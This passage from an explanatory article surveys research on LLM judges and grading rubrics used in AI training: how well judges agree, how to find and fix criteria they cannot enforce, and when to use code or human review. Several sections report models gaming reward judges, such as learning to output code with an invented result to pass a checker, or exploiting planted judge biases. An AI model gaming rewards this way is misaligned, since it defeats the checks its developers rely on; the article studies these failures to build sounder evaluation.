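| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 29.7% |

The judges agreed almost equally well on the AgentEval and Inverse CAI criteria, but the Inverse CAI criteria were much easier to exploit. The judges agreed least on the Auto-Rubric criteria, which had the lowest Verified Fool Rate. High agreement doesn't show that criteria are hard to exploit, because judges that miss the same flaw will agree on responses that contain it.

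The absolute rates are uncertain because people who checked the third model's work confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits it had reported. If that share applies both before and after the rewriting, the confirmed rates would be about 34% and 26%, not counting any exploits the model missed. Roy and colleagues also haven't tested the rewritten criteria in training, where the model usually doesn't see the criteria but makes far more than 500 attempts and learns from each one.

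### The case for tolerating errors

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 12 judges on HealthBench and on PRBench, a benchmark of legal and financial questions. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 served as reference judges. The table shows six of the training judges and how the models trained against them scored on HealthBench's hard questions. The *D* − *F* column is estimated from the paper's reported accuracy, precision and recall.

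| Training judge | Agreement with reference judges | *D* − *F*, in points | Score, 8B model | Score, 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 71 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 61 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 58 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 55 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 33 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 8 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| *No training* | – | – | *0.16* | *0.08* |

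Training with most of the judges improved both models, even with one judge that disagreed with the references on a third of its verdicts. Across all the benchmarks, models trained with Gemma 4 26B averaged only one point below those trained with the best judge in each case. Grading 1,000 tasks with Gemma cost $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results, so someone choosing a judge in advance might not do as well.

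The exceptions matter more for a tester. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had nearly the same *D* − *F*, but training against Gemma produced some of the best models, while training against Qwen left models worse than no training. Qwen's agreement score did not predict this, and the researchers don't know the cause. It may be a technical problem rather than a blind spot, since Qwen also failed to return a verdict on 8% of criteria in an earlier check.

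These judges made natural errors, so the study is more realistic than one that flips rewards at random. But Plesner and colleagues measured those errors only in total and on fixed responses. They didn't test whether the trained models had learned to exploit the judges. On PRBench, responses grew from around 2,000 tokens to nearly 5,000, close to the limit, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra text was useful.

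Training was also shorter than in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. Plesner and colleagues' HealthBench runs used about 96,000 graded responses, while Mahmoud and colleagues' model had produced roughly 400,000 by step 200, when its HealthBench score began to fall under the weaker judge. The models and data differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but Plesner and colleagues may have stopped before a similar decline could appear. The two studies also agree more than their titles suggest, since the weaker judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study still improved the model.

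### Random errors and blind spots

The two judges described earlier each detect 80% of violations, but one misses them at random and the other always misses the same fifth. Suppose both wrongly flag 5% of good responses, and the violations the second judge misses are causal claims in a summary's final recommendation.

With the random judge, a response that meets the criterion passes 95% of the time, and one that violates it passes 20% of the time. Meeting the criterion therefore raises the chance of passing by 75 percentage points, which is *D* − *F*, whatever form the violation takes. Random errors make this difference smaller and learning slower, but the model still gains by meeting the criterion.

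With the other judge, the difference is 95 points for the violations it catches. For the violations it misses, the difference is −5 points, because they always pass and good responses pass 95% of the time. Breaking the criterion in those ways therefore earns slightly more reward on average. Both judges have the same overall *D* − *F*, and a paired test that reports only the overall rates can't distinguish them.

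Experiments with random errors mostly support this reasoning. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. But tolerance varies between models. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

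Egashira and colleagues compared random and consistent errors by adding different kinds of errors to a perfect checker, which they used to train two small models to add and subtract decimals. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. A checker that consistently rejected correct answers in a common format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

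Consistently accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, it passed nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and the models stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the models learned to write code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker. When the keyword was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because a model can open with that word and still do the sum correctly.

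The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. One checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low. Another accepted errors in only one direction, so it made strictly fewer mistakes at the start. The models did worse with the second checker, apparently because it pushed them steadily in that direction.

A blind spot causes this much harm only if the model finds it and can repeat what works. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined existing gaps in a set of programming tests. Gupta and Joshi report that these gaps inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but made no difference to accuracy on other tests, and that the model didn't exploit them more over 800 steps. In another study they cite, researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

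So we shouldn't expect random errors and blind spots to do the same harm, and evidence that training works despite one doesn't show that it works despite the other. Natural judges make both kinds of error, in proportions that can't be determined from an agreement score. Running the judge several times on each failing version can help separate them, as can reporting a detection rate for each kind of violation.

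Even a careful test before training covers only the responses the model writes at the start. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a judge's errors on the model's own outputs at the beginning and end of training. For a paired test, this means taking new references from the latest version of the model and editing those. People can also check a sample of the criteria that the judge has just begun to pass. If people had agreed with the panel, a sample of 30 from the medical run with the weaker judge would have included about 12 wrong passes at the first check and about 20 at the end.

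## What to do with a criterion the judge cannot enforce

In the earlier example, the judge got six of the 20 pairs wrong, missing five violations and rejecting one good reference. The tester should find out why before changing anything, because each cause has a different remedy. Rewording the criterion won't help if the judge never received the study's methods, and a stronger judge won't help if the pairs are mislabeled.

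### Finding the cause

A few cheap checks separate the likely causes.

| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two people label both versions, using only the text that the judge received | They agree with each other but not with the tester | Faulty pair |
| | They disagree with each other | Vague criterion |
| | They can't decide until they see the full source | Missing evidence |
| The judge grades each part of the criterion separately | It gets the parts right | Compound criterion |
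| A stronger judge grades the same versions with the same prompt | It gets them right | Weak judge |

The two people should review all 20 pairs. If they review only the six failures, they can remove faulty pairs that counted against the judge but not those that counted in its favour, so the test pass rate can only go up.

Faulty labels can be common among the failures. *RubricCraft* generates and repairs rubrics for spreadsheet tasks, and made some repairs only after comparing attempts by three models. AI agents audited 19 of these repairs and found that the benchmark's reference workbook was wrong in 11 of the tasks. They also judged that four repairs had made the rubric worse, for example by accepting a mistake that all three models shared. When several strong models disagree with a label, the tester should check it again, but shouldn't simply reverse it.

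Having a model read the rubric and name the fault would be quicker, but Claude Opus 4.8 was often wrong when Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. They made 720 damaged versions of 60 expert-written rubrics, giving each version one of eight kinds of fault, such as subjective wording, merged criteria or missing criteria. They then showed the model the 60 originals and the 480 versions with about half of the criteria damaged. It gave the right answer 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the originals as sound, and it identified none of the 60 versions with "ungrounded verification", where a criterion calls for a check without giving the judge a basis for it.

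A simple statistical classifier identified the fault in 75% of the damaged rubrics, using 17 measurements of each rubric. But the comparison gave the classifier an advantage. It was given the difference between each measurement and that of the undamaged original, which a tester with a real rubric doesn't have, and it didn't have to distinguish sound rubrics from damaged ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence against relying on a model's reading of a rubric than for using the classifier.

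*RubricCraft* looks for one of these faults by running the judge instead. It calls a criterion non-checkable if the judge can't base a verdict on the available evidence. For example, if an attempt changes only the style of a header on another sheet, it's unclear whether that violates "no other sheet is modified", so the verdict depends on the judge. The paper proposes repeating and paraphrasing the grading request to see whether the verdict changes. If it keeps changing, the criterion may well be non-checkable, but a stable verdict doesn't prove that the criterion is checkable, because a judge can interpret a vague rule the same way every time.

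### Supplying missing evidence

Adding evidence can improve a judge without any change to the criterion. The workbooks in the *RubricCraft* study had no stored results for their formulas. Recalculating them before grading roughly halved the rate at which verdicts changed between repeated gradings, which had been 16.5%. The judge had also passed between 43% and 52% of one model's wrong workbooks, and this fell to between 30% and 35%. (Some of the "wrong" workbooks may have been right, given the faulty references.)

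For the nurse summaries, the missing evidence might be the methods paragraph, or only a line such as "survey, no random assignment". Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, recommend putting the correct answer into any factual criterion, so the judge can compare the response with it instead of relying on memory. The judge must receive the same information in real use, or the test will overstate how well the judge works.

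### Rewording the criterion

Mehta and colleagues check each criterion with a nearly paired test, and reword it if the judge's mistakes show it is ambiguous. One criterion for a poem was "avoid alliteration", and the judge flagged the phrase "his heart". The criterion's author then specified poetic alliteration, meaning the repetition of stressed consonants at the start of words, and the judge gave the right verdict on both versions of the poem.

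A rewording can also create new errors. *RubricWorld* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both the share of wrong decisions that each rubric edit corrects and the share of correct decisions that it makes wrong. In the paper's example, an edit corrects 6 of 20 wrong decisions and makes 2 of 80 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, but that increase alone does not show the two new errors.

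Counting only the misses that the judge now catches can make a useless edit to the criterion look good. Suppose a judge has an independent 80% chance of catching each violation on each run. It will miss about 4 of 20 failing versions. If the tester rewords the criterion in a way that has no effect and reruns only those four, the judge will catch about three of them, and the rewording will seem to have fixed most of the problem. Rerunning all 20 would also show about three new misses among the 16 that the judge caught the first time.

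The *RubricWorld* system proposes five edits at a time, predicts the effects of each, and tests the most promising one. It accepts the edit only if tests on unused answers show with statistical confidence that it corrects enough errors and spoils few enough correct decisions. On student essays scored from 1 to 6, the system raised gpt-5-mini's accuracy from 18.2% to 46.7%, while the best competing method reached 24.1%. Across three datasets, three judges and three measures, it had the best result in 20 of 27 comparisons.

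The essay result may not carry over to a pass/fail criterion. Random guessing among six scores would be right about 17% of the time, so the judge's accuracy with the original rubric was close to chance. Much of the gain may come from showing the judge where one score ends and the next begins.

When the acceptance check relied on observed results alone, the accepted edits made 7.8% of correct decisions wrong. Requiring statistical confidence reduced this to 3.2% and lowered agreement with the human scores by less than one point on a 100-point scale. It's unclear how strict the check was in practice. According to the paper, an edit must correct at least 80% of the errors it targets, but the edits the system chose to test corrected only 16.2% on average.

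Asking a model to write better criteria may not help much. Qian and colleagues asked a model for criteria that were valid, that separated good responses from bad, and that different judges would score alike. The variance between two judges' scores fell only from 0.275 to 0.273. Choosing among candidate wordings by how judges scored real responses lowered the variance to 0.251.

### Why a new wording needs new pairs

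The tester has usually seen the six failures before rewriting the criterion, so the new wording may work only on those six. For example, a judge given the criterion "fail any summary of a survey that says 'caused', 'drove up' or 'was the reason for'" might get every original pair right and still pass a summary that says "led to".

The new pairs should therefore include violations that the tester didn't have in mind while rewriting. The judge should grade them under both the old and the new wording, to show which verdicts the change corrected and which it made wrong. If 36 verdicts that were correct under the old wording all stay correct, the tester can conclude with 95% one-sided confidence that the new wording makes fewer than 8% of correct verdicts wrong, which is the limit in *RubricWorld*.

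### Splitting the criterion

*Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, argues for scoring each criterion separately, because a judge is then less likely to confuse two requirements or let its opinion of one affect the other, and the tester can see which criteria are unreliable. Small judge models may benefit most. In Shergadwala's (2026) *The Stability Trap*, a study of judges that check whether AI systems follow their instructions, verdicts were nearly always the same from one run to the next, but a small model's verdicts on one compound rule matched only 88.6% of the time.

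But splitting can go too far. Mehta and colleagues recommend "maximum viable atomicity", which means dividing a criterion no further than the smallest parts that still mean something. Suppose a tester splits the nurse criterion into "states the study's design" and "makes a clear claim about the result". The sentence "In this survey of 412 nurses, longer shifts caused more errors" meets both but violates the original criterion, because neither part covers how the claim relates to the design.

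Their evidence doesn't show how finely to divide a criterion. Training a small model on their rubrics raised the share of criteria it met from 57.9% to 73.4%, but they ran the training once and didn't compare finer and coarser versions of the same rubrics.

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five grading methods with five models on four sets of expert-graded responses. The table shows the average error across the five models, as a percentage of the scoring range.

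| Method | Student essays | Harmful responses | Biology questions | DNA-ordering tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 12.9% | 11.9% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Rubric split into weighted parts | 15.6% | 25.7% | – | – |
| One listed item at a time | – | – | 14.6% | 9.2% |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 13.5% | 45.4% | 18.2% | 11.7% |
| Automatically optimised prompt | 25.8% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 19.0% |

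The report recommends the single prompt as the default, and the averages support this on three of the four sets. They are weaker evidence against splitting, because the method in the second row also fitted the weights of the parts to 85 artificial responses, and those weights may have caused its errors. The study also measured errors in the total score, and these can increase even if the judge enforces each part correctly.

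Grading one item at a time is closer to what a tester would do with a compound criterion. On the biology questions, it reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5% and helped the two "mini" models slightly, while the two largest models did slightly worse. With 48 responses, only Haiku's change is clearly larger than the noise. All five models did worse on the DNA-ordering tasks.

Some of the worst results for the elaborate prompts look like malfunctions. With the rewritten rubric for harmful responses, four of the five models had errors between 43.6% and 43.7%, which suggests they gave nearly every response the same score. Dev and colleagues think the optimised prompts did badly because the optimiser had fitted them to artificial responses. A tester who tunes a prompt on edited pairs runs the same risk. All five were older models without reasoning, so newer judges may handle complicated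 prompts better.

If the tester splits a criterion, the judge should grade every part. Qian and colleagues tried a shortcut in which the judge first picked out the headings that seemed to contain a violation, then checked only the criteria under those headings. The shortcut did worse than checking everything in all six comparisons, by up to 7.5 points, because the second step could not catch violations that the first step missed.

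### Moving countable requirements into code

The main experiment in *The Stability Trap* shows why a judge shouldn't count words. Four models graded artificial performance reviews and career statements against the rules in the instructions of the system that wrote them. Each model graded every text 90 times at its least random setting. Their verdicts agreed with one another more than 99% of the time, on average. But for the length limit, the most common word count in a judge's explanations appeared in only 19% of runs for the reviews and 30% for the statements. A judge might pass the same text in two runs, citing a count of 185 words in one and 192 in the other.

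Both of those counts are under a limit of 200, so the verdict could be right every time. Shergadwala measured the judges' consistency but not their accuracy. A miscount is more likely to change the verdict near the limit, where a paired test with a 198-word reference and a 203-word failing version would expose the error. Code can count the words exactly at almost no cost. Shergadwala recommends code for every rule it can settle, including required phrases and valid file formats, and would keep LLM judges for matters such as tone and meaning.

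Code can also take over part of a criterion. The study left out conditional rules, such as "if the employee is eligible, mention promotion", because a judge that sees only the text can't tell whether a missing mention is a mistake. The nurse criterion is also conditional, since it forbids a summary from claiming a cause if the summarised study didn't assign people at random. Code could look up whether that study was randomised and ask the judge only whether the summary claims that one thing caused another, then fail the summary if the answer is yes and the study wasn't randomised.

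The judge now answers a simpler question and no longer needs the methods paragraph. But the rule is cruder, because a summary of a randomised trial would pass even if it made a causal claim about something the researchers didn't assign, such as the nurses' age. The combined check needs its own pairs, including one that tests this case.

### When to run the test again

A change anywhere in the judge's prompt can affect how well it enforces a criterion. In one example, Pu and colleagues made the same edit to two versions of a rubric. In the first, the edit corrected 41 scores and made 10 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 27.4% to 33.6%. In the second, it corrected 7 and made 23 wrong, lowering accuracy from 28.6% to 25.4%. They don't claim to know how common this is. But if a judge grades ten criteria in one prompt, a tester who rewords one of them should rerun the pairs for all ten.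 If each criterion has its own prompt, only the reworded one needs retesting.

A new judge model also needs a new test, even if it is stronger than the old one. In the RAND comparison, GPT-4.1 mini had an error of 11.6% with the automatically optimised prompts for harmful responses, while the larger GPT-4.1 had an error of 46.9%.

When the judge's model changes, the old pairs are a better test than new ones, provided that nobody has adjusted the prompt to fit them. Reusing them means that any difference in the results comes from the judge and not from harder or easier pairs. They are also worth rerunning at regular intervals, since a provider may update a model without changing its name.

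### Leaving the criterion to people, or dropping it

A judge that can't enforce a criterion alone may still save people work. In the earlier example, a stricter pass mark gave 95% detection and 20% false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 responses were violations, the judge would flag 275 responses, and people could read only those and find 95 of the violations. This works only if some pass mark gives high detection.

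Human reviewers also have to be able to apply the criterion. Dev and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with small groups of non-experts, three for each task. The model's error was three points lower than the groups' on student essays and not clearly different on biology questions, and it cost less than a thousandth as much. For the nurse criterion, the reviewer should know what a survey can establish.

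If no suitable person has time, the remaining choice is to drop the criterion. If the judge always passes the criterion, it adds the same amount to every score, so removing it doesn't change the ranking of the responses. Dropping it also keeps people from assuming that the score covers it. Anyone who publishes the score should say which requirement it leaves out.

Choosing a whole rubric only by how judges behave does more harm. When Qian and colleagues did this, 17.8% of their choices failed a check on whether they were valid requirements for the task. The opposite mistake is to remove a criterion because every response passes it. *RubricCraft* flags such criteria but doesn't treat them as defective on that evidence alone, since every response may rightly meet a safety requirement.

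Mehta and colleagues make a similar complaint about IFEval, a benchmark that uses only requirements that code can check. They point out that a model can write nonsense and still pass if it avoids commas and the letter "c". A rubric for the nurse summaries that kept only the easiest criteria might check the length, the type of study and the number of participants, so "In this survey of 412 nurses, longer shifts caused more errors" would get full marks.
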